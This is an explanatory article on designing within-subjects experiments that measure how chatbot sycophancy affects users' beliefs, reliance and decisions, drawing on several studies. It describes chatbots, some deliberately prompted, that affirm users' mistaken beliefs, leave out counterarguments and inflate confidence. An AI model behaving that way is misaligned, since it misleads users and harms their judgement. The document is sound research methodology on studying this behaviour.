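# Within-subjects experiments on how chatbot sycophancy affects users

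## What a within-subjects sycophancy experiment measures

In a within-subjects experiment on chatbot sycophancy, every participant uses two or more versions of a chatbot that differ in how readily they agree with or flatter the user. The researcher compares what the same person believed, did and noticed with each version. These experiments complement benchmarks, which test a model's replies without involving users. A benchmark can show that a chatbot gives in to a mistaken claim, but not whether the person who made the claim becomes more attached to it.

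### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. This includes both agreement with the user's claim and flattery of the user, which an experimenter has to keep separate.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use a subtraction problem to distinguish sycophantic agreement from sycophantic praise. A user says they believe that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks the model for the answer. If the model replies 5, although it gives 6 when nobody suggests an answer, it is agreeing sycophantically. If it calls the user brilliant, it is flattering them, whatever answer it gives. If the user had said 6 and the model had agreed, the agreement would have been genuine, so identifying sycophantic agreement requires knowing whether the user's claim was true. By adding a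 suitable vector to a model's internal activations, the researchers could also raise the rate of either behaviour while leaving the rate of the other almost unchanged.

Some praise is deserved, so praise needs its own standard. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues count praise as sycophantic only when it exceeds what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability justify. "Great job" suits a five-year-old who solves a simple arithmetic problem but is excessive for an engineer who does the same.

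Researchers do not use the word "sycophancy" consistently. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 covered open agreement with a user's errors on checkable matters and 12 covered open praise. They also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while language that merely conveys deference averaged 0.21. The choice of definition can reverse a finding. Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of factual disputes and the least on a benchmark of personal advice.

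An experiment has to state which behaviour it varies. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) varied only agreement, and its two chatbots were meant to behave alike unless the user had made a mistake. *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied moral dilemmas with no agreed right answer, so it could not define sycophancy by the user's mistakes. It tested what it calls active sycophancy, in which a chatbot praised the participant's choice and disparaged the alternative, and passive sycophancy, in which a chatbot never disagreed and stressed that the decision was the participant's own. Readers can infer little about flattery in a debugging assistant from the effects of the actively sycophantic chatbot, and the two experiments should not be pooled as if they had tested the same thing.

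### Within-subjects, between-subjects and pre-post

In a within-subjects design every participant goes through all the conditions, where a condition is one version of the chatbot or a control without a chatbot. In a between-subjects design each participant gets one condition only. The difference is easiest to see in the arithmetic. Write *Y* for some outcome, such as the accuracy of a person's beliefs after the conversation. A within-subjects experiment yields, for each participant *i*, a difference

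*D*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ(more sycophantic) − *Y*ᵢ(less sycophantic),

and the average of these differences estimates the effect of sycophancy. In a between-subjects experiment *D*ᵢ does not exist for anyone, since nobody has used both chatbots, and the researcher subtracts one group's average from another's.

A researcher can ask people the same question before and after a conversation without exposing each person to more than one treatment condition, so repeating the question does not by itself make a design within-subjects. People often confuse the two, partly because "repeated measures" can refer to either. *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) describes the usual survey experiment in political science as a between-subjects design that measures the outcome once, after the treatment, and contrasts it with designs that measure the outcome repeatedly.

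*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) used a between-subjects design with a pre-post measure. Its 200 participants each discussed three policy topics with a chatbot, and reported an opinion and their confidence in it before and after each discussion. Each person therefore answered the opinion question six times, but kept the same one of four chatbot personas throughout, so comparing personas means comparing different people.

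An experiment is within-subjects if each participant experiences every condition, whether or not it measures them before and after. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, two of which show the difference. In Study 4, participants completed surveys before and after three weeks of conversations, but each was assigned a single chatbot, so the study is between-subjects. In Study 5, every participant tried three chatbots and then chose one, so the study is within-subjects even though its main outcome has no "before" measurement.

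Whether a design is within-subjects depends on how many of the compared chatbots each person used, not on how many questionnaires they filled in. Bo and colleagues had participants use both chatbots and take a belief quiz before and after each, so *D*ᵢ is the difference between two changes.

### One session, from start to finish

Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates, who knew the basics of machine learning but weren't experts, to repair two short programs in a session of up to 90 minutes. Each program trained a predictive model and contained four conceptual errors that the researchers had planted. One used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to identify people with high incomes. The other used logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, to identify good wines.

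Participants first filled out a demographic form and took a five-question quiz on machine learning, rating their confidence in each answer. The researchers called it a screening quiz, but they set no further skill requirement for entry and used the quiz to describe how much participants knew. A warm-up task then introduced the notebook in which participants would edit and run code.

Next the researchers assigned the first pairing of task and chatbot, such as the random forest with the more sycophantic chatbot. Before any conversation, the participant looked over the code and the model's scores and wrote down some hypotheses about what was wrong. This gave the sycophantic chatbot beliefs to agree with. In pilot sessions, people had asked things like "tell me what's wrong with the code", which reveals no belief, and the two chatbots then behaved much the same. The researchers acknowledge that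 the written hypotheses also made the conversations less natural.

Next, the first belief quiz listed twelve statements about the program, such as "The training dataset has outliers". The participant rated each one on a slider from −100 (confident that it is false) to 100 (confident that it is true). Both tasks used the same twelve statements, but only some had the same answer in both. Six were true in each task.

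The participant then worked with the chatbot for 10 to 15 minutes. They could ask for code, definitions or theory, and the researchers encouraged them to start with the written hypotheses. Afterwards, the participant retook the quiz while thinking aloud and rated eight statements about the experience, such as "I can rely on the chatbot", on a seven-point scale.

That completed one round, meaning one task under one condition and its questionnaires. The participant then repeated the steps with the other program and the other chatbot, and the session ended with an interview about both. The researchers never told the participant that they had altered the chatbots to be more or less sycophantic, or even that the two behaved differently.

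### Belief, reliance and awareness

The session provides evidence about the participant's beliefs, reliance and awareness. The quizzes measure what the participant believes about the task. Reliance is what the participant does with the chatbot's advice. Bo and colleagues coded it from the sequence of questions, replies and code changes, and counted it as over-reliance when a participant made a wrong change to the code because the chatbot recommended it. Awareness is whether the participant recognized that a chatbot was sycophantic, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the interview.

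An invented participant, Nadia, shows why one of these cannot substitute for another. She starts with the wine program and the sycophantic chatbot. She thinks the wine model is overfit, meaning it has learned noise in its training data, and that it needs a stronger penalty on complexity. This is one of the misconceptions Bo and colleagues listed for the task. The model is actually underfit because the penalty is already too strong. The quiz includes the true statement "The model does not suffer from overfitting", and Nadia sets the slider at −60.

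She tells the chatbot that she wants to fix the overfitting. It says her diagnosis is well founded and gives her code that strengthens the penalty. She runs the code, but the score does not improve. She spends the remaining minutes adjusting the same setting. On the second quiz, she moves the slider to −70. She rates the chatbot six out of seven for helpfulness.

In the second round she has the random forest and the less sycophantic chatbot. She suspects the features need rescaling, which makes no difference to this kind of model. She gives a rating of 50 to the quiz statement that differences of scale hurt performance, which is false here. The researchers flip the sign on false statements so that a positive score always means a correct belief, which makes her score −50. This chatbot explains why scale is irrelevant and points her to the imbalance in the data, where one class outnumbers the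 other ten to one. She makes the correction it suggests, the model improves, and her second answer scores +40. She again gives six out of seven. When asked in the interview whether the chatbots differed, she says they seemed the same.

On these two statements, her belief moved by −10 with the sycophantic chatbot and by +90 with the other, so *D* = −10 − 90 = −100. The real analysis averages over all twelve statements. She kept her wrong belief and acted on bad advice without noticing anything wrong. Her helpfulness ratings alone would have shown no difference between the chatbots.

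Other combinations are equally possible. Nadia might have run the bad code and then dropped her theory after seeing the score, which would be over-reliance followed by a corrected belief. She might have pasted in the good code without understanding it, relying on the chatbot appropriately but learning nothing. Or she might have found the first chatbot suspiciously agreeable and followed it anyway because she had no better idea. This last case is the reason to separate awareness from influence, since a person can recognise sycophancy and still follow the chatbot's advice, or resist bad advice without noticing anything about the chatbot.

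### Why the order matters

Nadia's −100 can't yet be attributed to sycophancy alone, because she used the less sycophantic chatbot second, when she already knew the notebook and the quiz, and on a different program. A period effect is a change between rounds that would occur in any condition, for instance from practice or fatigue. There may also be carryover, an effect of an earlier condition that persists into a later round. If Nadia had started with the chatbot that corrected her, she might have learned to doubt her first idea and kept doing so with the sycophantic chatbot.

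Researchers reduce the effects of period and task differences by counterbalancing, which means spreading participants over different sequences so that each condition appears equally often in each position and with each task. Two chatbots and two tasks give four sequences, and Bo and colleagues assigned them with a Latin square, a table of sequences in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each position. Period and task differences then tend to cancel in the average over participants, though they remain in each person's score. Counterbalancing does not remove differential carryover, where one chatbot has a stronger after-effect than the other.

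### Four experiments

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a fourth experiment, from economics, in which each participant made ten decisions drawn at random from a set of thirty, such as how to invest a sum of money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then decided either without help or after talking to one of two chatbots. Every participant faced each of these three conditions three or four times. Unlike the debugging and moral-dilemma experiments and Study 5 of Ibrahim and colleagues, this experiment has a control without a chatbot, so it can compare sycophantic advice with no advice.

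Study 5 is also unusual in that each participant described one personal situation and discussed it with all three chatbots. The main outcome is the participant's choice of chatbot at the end, so the study produces no *D*ᵢ as defined above. It measures which chatbot people prefer after trying all three, not how each one affected their beliefs.

| Experiment | Conditions | Tasks | Sample | Outcomes |
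|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bo and colleagues | More and less sycophantic chatbot | Debugging two machine-learning programs, one per chatbot | 24 undergraduates | Belief quiz before and after; reliance coded from the work; ratings and interview; score of the repaired model |
| Ryu and colleagues | Actively sycophantic, passively sycophantic and neutral chatbot | Three moral dilemmas, one per chatbot | 31 adults with experience of AI | Choice, confidence and sense of responsibility before and after; open-minded thinking after; interview |
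| Conlon and Schwardmann | No chatbot, baseline chatbot and more sycophantic chatbot | Ten of 30 economic decisions | 1,510 US adults | Final choice relative to initial leaning; confidence; usefulness and enjoyment; wish to use the same chatbot again |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 5 | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbot, all unlabelled | One personal situation, with three conversational turns per chatbot | 500 US adults | Choice of the chatbot to continue with; reasons for the choice |

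## Deciding whether each participant should use every chatbot

All four experiments in the table above had each participant use several chatbots. Other large experiments on sycophancy had each participant use only one, usually because the researchers would have learned little about the effect they were studying from a second conversation.

The main advantage of a within-subjects design is that it removes the noise that differences between people, such as in knowledge, stubbornness and trust in machines, would otherwise add to the comparison of chatbots. The experiment therefore needs fewer participants than a between-subjects one. Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, gives the removal of this noise as the general argument for putting each person through every treatment. The drawbacks he lists are practice, carryover and sensitisation. Sensitisation means that going through several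 treatments alerts people to how the treatments differ, so they start paying attention to how agreeable a chatbot is.

Greenwald adds that a between-subjects design also has a context, that of a single treatment. Participants who rate the fairness of the only chatbot in the experiment have to compare it with something, perhaps the one they use at home, and each participant may choose a different comparison.

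The two designs can therefore disagree without either being faulty. Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn (2012), in *Experimental methods*, describe comparisons in economics and psychology where the designs gave the same result and others where they did not. Experimental economists usually default to the between-subjects design, but List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, argues that they should consider both for each experiment. The designs have roughly agreed in at least one case on sycophancy. In Study 2 of Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people each used one chatbot, and those with the sycophantic one rated it higher for emotional support and validation, but not for practical advice. In Study 5, people tried all three chatbots. Those who chose the sycophantic one tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful.

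For an experiment on sycophancy, the choice depends on four questions. It helps to ask them in this order, since an early answer can settle the matter:

1. Is the research question about prolonged use of one chatbot? If so, each participant should have one chatbot.
2. Will the first chatbot's effect on the outcome have faded, or have no bearing on the next task, when the second conversation begins? If not, each participant should have one chatbot.
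3. Are there at least as many comparable tasks as chatbots? If not, a within-subjects design works only if the participant can repeat the same task without the first attempt affecting the outcome.
4. Would meeting several chatbots reveal the purpose of the experiment and so change people's answers? If so, each participant should have one chatbot, unless their comparison of the chatbots is itself the outcome.

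If none of these rules it out, the within-subjects design is normally better because it gets more information from each person. The answers are often matters of degree. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, a belief about outliers in the wine data is barely relevant to the income data, but a habit of distrusting the chatbot could persist.

### Effects that build up

Some worries about sycophancy concern habits. Someone who gets weeks of affirmation from a chatbot might come to prefer it to their friends, and testing this requires people to use the same chatbot for weeks. In Study 4, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to a control group without one. Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had written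 around potentially unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

The main comparison is with the neutral group. Participants generally preferred friends and family to the chatbot for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group on a seven-point scale. That group was also less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70). Both effects are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no significant difference in intellectual humility or in time spent with other people.

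The study found only limited evidence that effects accumulate. The shift in where people would go for advice appeared early and persisted. Of the measures participants completed after every session, only the feeling that the chatbot understood them increased over the three weeks, and it increased faster in the sycophantic group. A one-session experiment could not have shown whether the early shift would last or fade by the following week.

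A within-subjects version would have taken nine weeks, three for each chatbot. In the actual study, 84.3% of the people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. If each further three-week block lost people at the same rate, only about 60% would finish. Any effect of the first chatbot on how participants saw their friends would also carry over into the second block, and a break long enough for it to fade would lead more people to drop out.

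### Effects that one conversation cannot reset

In a drug trial, researchers can wait for the first drug to leave the body before giving the second. But if the first chatbot changes a participant's mind, there is no known waiting time after which that effect will have worn off. This problem is worst when both conversations are about the same topic.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot. According to their 2025 preprint of the same title, participants first had to recall a conflict very similar to one of four examples, such as excluding someone or making someone uncomfortable. They then had eight exchanges with a version of GPT-4o that was instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable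 and unjustified.

Afterwards, people who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.03 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

If these participants had then discussed the same conflict with the other chatbot, those who had just been told they were right would no longer have held their original view of it, and they might have had less to say. In Study 3 of Ibrahim and colleagues, 592 people each discussed a personal situation with one chatbot, and those with the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (*d* = 0.26). The first conversation's effect on the second would therefore depend on which chatbot came first. This is differential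 carryover, for which the textbook chapter *Within-Subjects* recommends a between-subjects design.

Asking each participant for a second conflict would not have solved the problem. Cheng and colleagues recruited 1,713 people for this experiment and turned away 881 who could not recall one conflict close enough to the examples. Even fewer could have recalled two, and a person is rarely equally at fault in both.

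The case for assigning each person to only one condition is weaker in the other two experiments that Cheng and colleagues report. In those experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from a Reddit forum and read a single reply. The effects on how strongly people felt they were in the right were larger, at 2.07 and 1.55 points. Researchers can write as many fictional dilemmas as they need, so they can pair each chatbot with a different one. Ryu and colleagues did this, giving each participant three dilemmas, one per chatbot.

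None of these experiments had a neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues had found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The 1.03 points are therefore the difference between the effects of approval and condemnation, and some of that difference may come from the condemnation. A within-subjects design would not have separated the two effects.

An experiment about a personal problem can sometimes use a within-subjects design. Study 5 of Ibrahim and colleagues could use the same situation for all three chatbots because its outcome was which chatbot the participant chose. If the researchers had instead asked what participants now thought of the situation, they could not have determined which chatbot had influenced the answer.

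Political attitudes raise a similar difficulty. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. One group used GPT-4o without special instructions, another a version that validated their views, and a third a disagreeable version that questioned their views. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs.

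Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the sycophantic chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions had no significant effect on extremity. Because these effects are so small, a carryover of a point or two would seriously distort a within-subjects comparison.

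The third experiment suggests why carryover would be likely. Rathje and colleagues divided the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots into versions that offered facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbot led to more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable one among participants who got facts, but the chatbots' effects did not differ among those who got none. If one-sided facts cause most of the effect on attitudes, participants will still know those facts when they use the next chatbot.

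A researcher could have each participant discuss a different topic with each chatbot. The second experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, but each participant used only one chatbot. Separate topics would prevent facts from one conversation from carrying over to the next, but attitudes might still carry over, because people's positions on such issues tend to go together along party lines.

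### Tasks that work only once

Participants may be unable to repeat a task even if their attitudes don't change. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied whether sycophancy keeps people from discovering a hidden rule, and someone who has discovered the rule can't discover it again.

They start with an idealised learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. After seeing some evidence *d*₀, the learner settles on a hypothesis *h*\* and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would respond with a new example from the real process. A sycophantic one draws its example *d*₁ from *p*(*d* | *h*\*), the examples one would expect if the learner were right. The learner takes it for independent evidence and updates:

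*p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) ∝ *p*(*d*₁ | *h*) *p*(*h* | *d*₀).

The average probability that many learners assign to each hypothesis stays at its value before the conversation, *p*(*h* | *d*₀), so the group gets no closer to the truth. But each learner grows more confident in the hypothesis they happened to start with.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. Participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. A chatbot then showed them another sequence, and they repeated the process until they had made three guesses. Each person used one of five chatbots. If the guess was "increases by 2", the first, a confirming chatbot, might offer 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, while the second, a disconfirming one, might offer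 2-8-14, which fits only the real rule. The third gave even numbers from a random list, the fourth was GPT-5.1 without instructions about which sequences to choose, and the fifth had instructions to validate the participant enthusiastically.

Among the 504 people who gave a final guess, the share who found the rule was 29.5% with random sequences, 14.1% with disconfirming ones, 11.8% with the enthusiastic chatbot, 8.4% with the confirming one and 5.9% with ordinary GPT-5.1. Ordinary GPT-5.1 also inflated confidence about as much as explicitly sycophantic instructions did. The predicted difference between confirming and disconfirming sequences was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.143), so the clearest evidence is the fivefold gap between random sequences and ordinary GPT-5.1.

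It would be easy to invent a second hidden rule but hard to make it comparable to the first. Someone who learns that "increases by 2" was too narrow has learned how people go wrong on this kind of puzzle, and will probably guess more broadly next time. The debugging programs used by Bo and colleagues have a milder form of this problem. The 30 economic decisions used by Conlon and Schwardmann are less affected, since deciding how to invest money teaches little about how much to give to a stranger.

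Batista and Griffiths used separate groups, which left their comparison vulnerable to uneven dropout. In the random-sequence group, 16.1% of participants gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the people who left were mostly frustrated and unsure, the remaining ratings would overstate how confident random sequences made people. Dropout can spoil a within-subjects experiment too, but analysing only the people who finished every round at least compares the same people across conditions.

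### When the contrast gives the purpose away

Participants who have no second chatbot for comparison often see nothing odd about the one they use. In live conversations run by Cheng and colleagues, where each person used one chatbot, people called it objective or fair about equally often whether it had approved of their conduct or condemned it. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues, which also gave each participant one chatbot, people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

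Participants who use both a sycophantic chatbot and a non-sycophantic one may easily notice the difference, especially if one praises an opinion and the other attacks it. If they guess what the experiment is about, they may discount the sycophantic chatbot's advice. The experiment would then underestimate how much sycophancy influences ordinary users, who seldom see both flattering and critical answers to the same question. Researchers can reduce this risk by making the difference between the chatbots subtler, or by hiding the experiment's purpose from participants, as Bo and colleagues did.

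The contrast between chatbots is useful when the question is which one people prefer. Ibrahim and colleagues wanted participants in Study 5 to notice differences between the chatbots and choose among them, although they labelled the chatbots only as Models A, B and C and matched the labels to the styles at random.

If researchers can't tell in advance how much the contrast between chatbots will matter, they can randomise the order as a precaution and recruit enough people for the first round to be informative by itself. Nobody has used a second chatbot at that stage, so the first round is a between-subjects experiment.

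### Several tasks with one chatbot

Researchers can also repeat the task without changing the chatbot, as Naveed and Fain did in both of their experiments. The first used three policy topics in random order, namely content moderation, the four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. In the second, 198 people drafted two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. The four personas were objective, softly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic and a baseline without special instructions.

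Having each participant hold three discussions makes the results depend less on any one topic. But 600 discussions by 200 people provide less information than 600 discussions by different people, because a trusting person will tend to give trusting ratings all three times. The comparison of personas is still between groups of about 50 people.

The objective persona got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% of those with the baseline, although the overall test of this outcome narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.056). In the email experiment, the personas had no detectable effect on the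 quality of the final drafts.

Neither sycophantic persona got significantly better ratings than the baseline. Naveed and Fain suggest that the baseline was already quite sycophantic, and it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. But people who meet only one persona may be poor judges of how flattering it is, and this design can't separate the two explanations. Giving each participant a different persona for each topic would have let them compare personas, but the objective persona might have seemed rude right after a sycophantic one.

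Keeping each participant's chatbot persona constant is more realistic for studying how people get on with the one assistant they normally use. But it doesn't suit a study of whether people can tell assistants apart, because participants would need more than one to compare.

### Matching the question to the design

| Research question | Suitable design | Main reason | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does sycophancy keep people attached to technical mistakes? | Within-subjects, with a different problem for each chatbot | Beliefs about one program have little bearing on the other | Bo and colleagues |
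| Does it change many small decisions? | Within-subjects, with several decisions per condition | Comparable decisions are plentiful | Conlon and Schwardmann |
| Which chatbot do people choose after trying several? | Within-subjects, on the same topic | The participant's comparison is the outcome | Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 5 |
| Does it change how people judge their own conduct in a conflict? | Between-subjects | The first conversation changes their view of the conflict | Cheng and colleagues |
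| Does it make political attitudes more extreme? | Between-subjects, with a pre-post measure | People keep the facts and attitudes they acquire | Rathje and colleagues |
| Does it prevent people from discovering a rule? | Between-subjects | Solving one puzzle teaches people how to approach the next | Batista and Griffiths |
| Do weeks of use change people's relationships? | Between-subjects, with repeated surveys | Exposure has to be long and uninterrupted | Ibrahim and colleagues, Study 4 |
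| How do people respond to one assistant across several tasks? | Between-subjects for the chatbot, with repeated tasks | The assistant stays constant while the topic varies | Naveed and Fain |

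## Building chatbots that differ only in sycophancy

When each participant uses several chatbots, any difference between the chatbots can affect the results. If the sycophantic one also writes longer replies or knows less about the task, the experiment measures the effect of that too. Some of these differences are easy to remove, but a chatbot that agrees with a user's mistake inevitably gives less information than a candid one, because it has to leave out the correction.

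All four experiments used mainly system prompts to create their chatbots. These are standing instructions that the model receives but the user does not see. The experiments differ most in which chatbot they compared with the sycophantic one.

### A chatbot that agrees only with mistakes

Bo and colleagues wanted their two chatbots to differ as much as possible when a question contained a misconception. The high-sycophancy version should validate the user's belief and answer inaccurately, and the low-sycophancy version should do the opposite. When a question contained no misconception, users should not be able to tell the chatbots apart by validation or accuracy.

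The system therefore had to recognise misconceptions, and the researchers gave it the task solutions for this purpose. Each message went through two models:

1. The participant sends a message about the program.
2. An inference model reads the message, the conversation so far and a guide to the task. The guide lists the four planted errors with their fixes, and some wrong ideas that students are likely to have.
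3. The inference model writes down what the participant seems to believe and what they seem to misunderstand. If the message reveals nothing, it leaves the lists empty.
4. An answering model receives these lists, the conversation and the program, but not the solutions. It writes the reply that the participant sees.

Only the answering model differed between conditions. For Nadia, the invented participant who wanted to fix overfitting in the wine model, both versions of the answering model would get a note that she had the problem backwards, but only the low-sycophancy version would tell her.

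The low-sycophancy version needed no instruction to correct people, because the researchers found that GPT-4.1, the underlying model, already did so once it had an explicit list of misconceptions. To undo this tendency in the high-sycophancy version, they prompted it to begin every reply with an affirmation, affirm the user's beliefs even if they were flawed, suggest fixes that fitted those beliefs, and never contradict the user or hint at a better answer.

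The high version's prompt also included a style guide on headings, code blocks and tone, which the low version's prompt lacked. The guide specified GPT-4.1's usual friendly and detailed style, so it may have changed little, but one participant attributed the difference between the chatbots to formatting. Giving both versions the same guide would have ruled it out as a cause.

A more important limitation is that both chatbots had more information than an ordinary assistant would. Bo and colleagues compare them to a tutoring system that has the homework answers. This made the low-sycophancy version unusually good at spotting mistakes, while the high-sycophancy version had to withhold the information it was given about them. Two commercial assistants would probably differ less than these versions did.

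### Benchmarking the pair

Before the main experiment, the researchers tested the chatbots on 80 questions with misconceptions and 80 open questions, such as what a particular setting controls. They started from questions that five pilot participants had asked and added more by hand and with GPT-4o. GPT-4o then saw both chatbots' replies in random order, without knowing which was which, and judged which was more validating or more accurate, or whether they were the same. A machine-learning expert from outside the team also judged a small subset.

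| Questions | Criterion | Model judge prefers high / low | Human prefers high / low / neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a misconception | More validating | 90% / 8.75% | 77% / 3% / 20% |
| With a misconception | More accurate | 23% / 68% | 7% / 83% / 10% |
| Open | More validating | 55% / 43% | 63% / 3% / 33% |
| Open | More accurate | 45% / 52.5% | 23% / 40% / 37% |

These results come from head-to-head comparisons, so 23% is the share of questions on which the judge preferred the high version's answer for accuracy, not the share that version answered correctly.

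The pair clearly met the first goal but may not have met the second. On open questions, the model judge's ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly in validation (*p* = 0.37) or accuracy (*p* = 0.57). However, with 80 questions, the 12-point gap in validation has a margin of error of roughly 22 points, so the test is too imprecise to show that the chatbots were alike.

On open questions, the human annotator found the high version more validating in 63% of cases and the low version more validating in only 3%. The annotator and the model judge agreed just 55% of the time on this criterion, even though the researchers gave half credit when only one of them answered "same". Bo and colleagues suggest that the annotator noticed things the judge missed. The annotator's verdict is credible because the high version had to open every reply by affirming the user. A sentiment classifier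 also rated the high version's replies to open questions as slightly less negative. The chatbots therefore probably differed somewhat in general approval, as well as in how they treated mistakes.

Researchers who need two chatbots to be alike in some respect should decide beforehand how large a difference they can tolerate, then collect enough judgements to show that the real difference is smaller. For validation, at least some of the judges should be human.

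Bo and colleagues also checked that the sycophantic prompt had not made the model less capable in general. They tested both versions on two computer-science sections of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic knowledge, with 100 questions each. The high-sycophancy version scored 82% on the college-level section and 95% on the high-school section, while the low-sycophancy version scored 80% and 96%. The high version's poor answers to questions based on misconceptions therefore came from its instructions to agree, not from a general loss of ability. But MMLU questions contain no user beliefs and need no conversation, so similar scores don't show that the chatbots were equally helpful to someone working on a program.

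### Adding one sentence to the prompt

Conlon and Schwardmann made a much smaller change. Their baseline prompt asked for a friendly conversation about a decision, with replies of about two sentences. The more sycophantic version added one instruction: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." They ran each prompt on both GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. The chatbots did not need the right answer, and most of the decisions had none.

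The researchers supplied a default opening message that described the decision and stated which way the participant was leaning. This gave the chatbot a view to agree with, as the written hypotheses did in the debugging experiment. Participants edited the message only about 14% of the time. The default message also let the researchers send identical openings to both versions of the chatbot and compare the first replies.

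To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations across the 30 decisions, each favouring one of two directions. For a decision about how much paid work to take on, the extra money favours more work and boredom favours less. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read every conversation and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. Call the two directions "up" and "down", and let *P*(up | leaning up) be the chance that the chatbot raises a given "up" consideration with a participant who is leaning up. The measure of selectivity is then

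*S* = [*P*(up | leaning up) − *P*(down | leaning up)] + [*P*(down | leaning down) − *P*(up | leaning down)].

The regression results give, in percentage points,

*S*(baseline) = (41.0 − 24.5) + (39.1 − 26.9) = 28.7,

*S*(more sycophantic) = (47.7 − 15.6) + (41.9 − 15.3) = 58.7.

On average, the baseline chatbot was about 14 points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the participant's leaning, and the more sycophantic chatbot was about 29 points more likely to. Conlon and Schwardmann give the baseline figure as 28.7 points, but that is *S*, which adds the gap for people leaning up to the gap for people leaning down, so the average gap is half as large. The ratio between the two chatbots is the same either way.

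Averaging over the two directions also shows how the extra sentence worked:

| Chatbot | Chance of raising a supporting consideration | Chance of raising an opposing one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40% | 26% |
| More sycophantic | 45% | 15% |

The more sycophantic chatbot offered slightly more support and much less opposition. The manipulation therefore consisted mostly of leaving out counterarguments, although the instruction mentioned only confidence.

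A chatbot's later replies depend partly on what the participant has said, so a difference between whole conversations could partly reflect the participants. The first replies to the default messages avoid this problem. In those replies, selectivity was 23.4 points for the baseline and 66.2 for the more sycophantic version, so the prompt itself caused a large difference.

Conversations lasted three minutes on average in both conditions, and the chatbots wrote a similar amount, 168 words per conversation with the baseline prompt and 161 with the second prompt. But ratings of agreement and flattery both rose with the second prompt in all 30 tasks. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of selective argument, agreement and flattery, because it varied them together.

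The baseline was itself sycophantic, so it is a good stand-in for the assistants people use. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found that about 65% were less sycophantic than the baseline, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the added sentence. Comparing the two versions therefore tests the effect of making assistants more sycophantic than they are, not the effect of removing their sycophancy.

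Adding the same sentence to a prompt can have different effects on different models. Compared with the baseline prompt, one such sentence moved choices towards people's initial leanings by about 0.27 standard deviations with GPT-5.2 but only 0.08 with GPT-4o. A prompt that worked in a published experiment therefore needs to be tested again on the model used in the next experiment.

### Neutral, passive and challenging chatbots

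Experiments about moral dilemmas or personal problems usually have no planted error for the comparison chatbot to correct, so the researcher has to choose among several reasonable ways for a non-sycophantic chatbot to behave.

Ryu and colleagues based their chatbots on the sociologist Erving Goffman's theory of face-work, which describes how people protect one another's standing in conversation. The actively sycophantic chatbot protected the user's positive face, or wish for approval. Its prompt described a warm friend who stands completely on the user's side. The passively sycophantic chatbot protected the user's negative face, or wish for autonomy, by acting as a respectful friend who keeps some distance and avoids advice or judgement.

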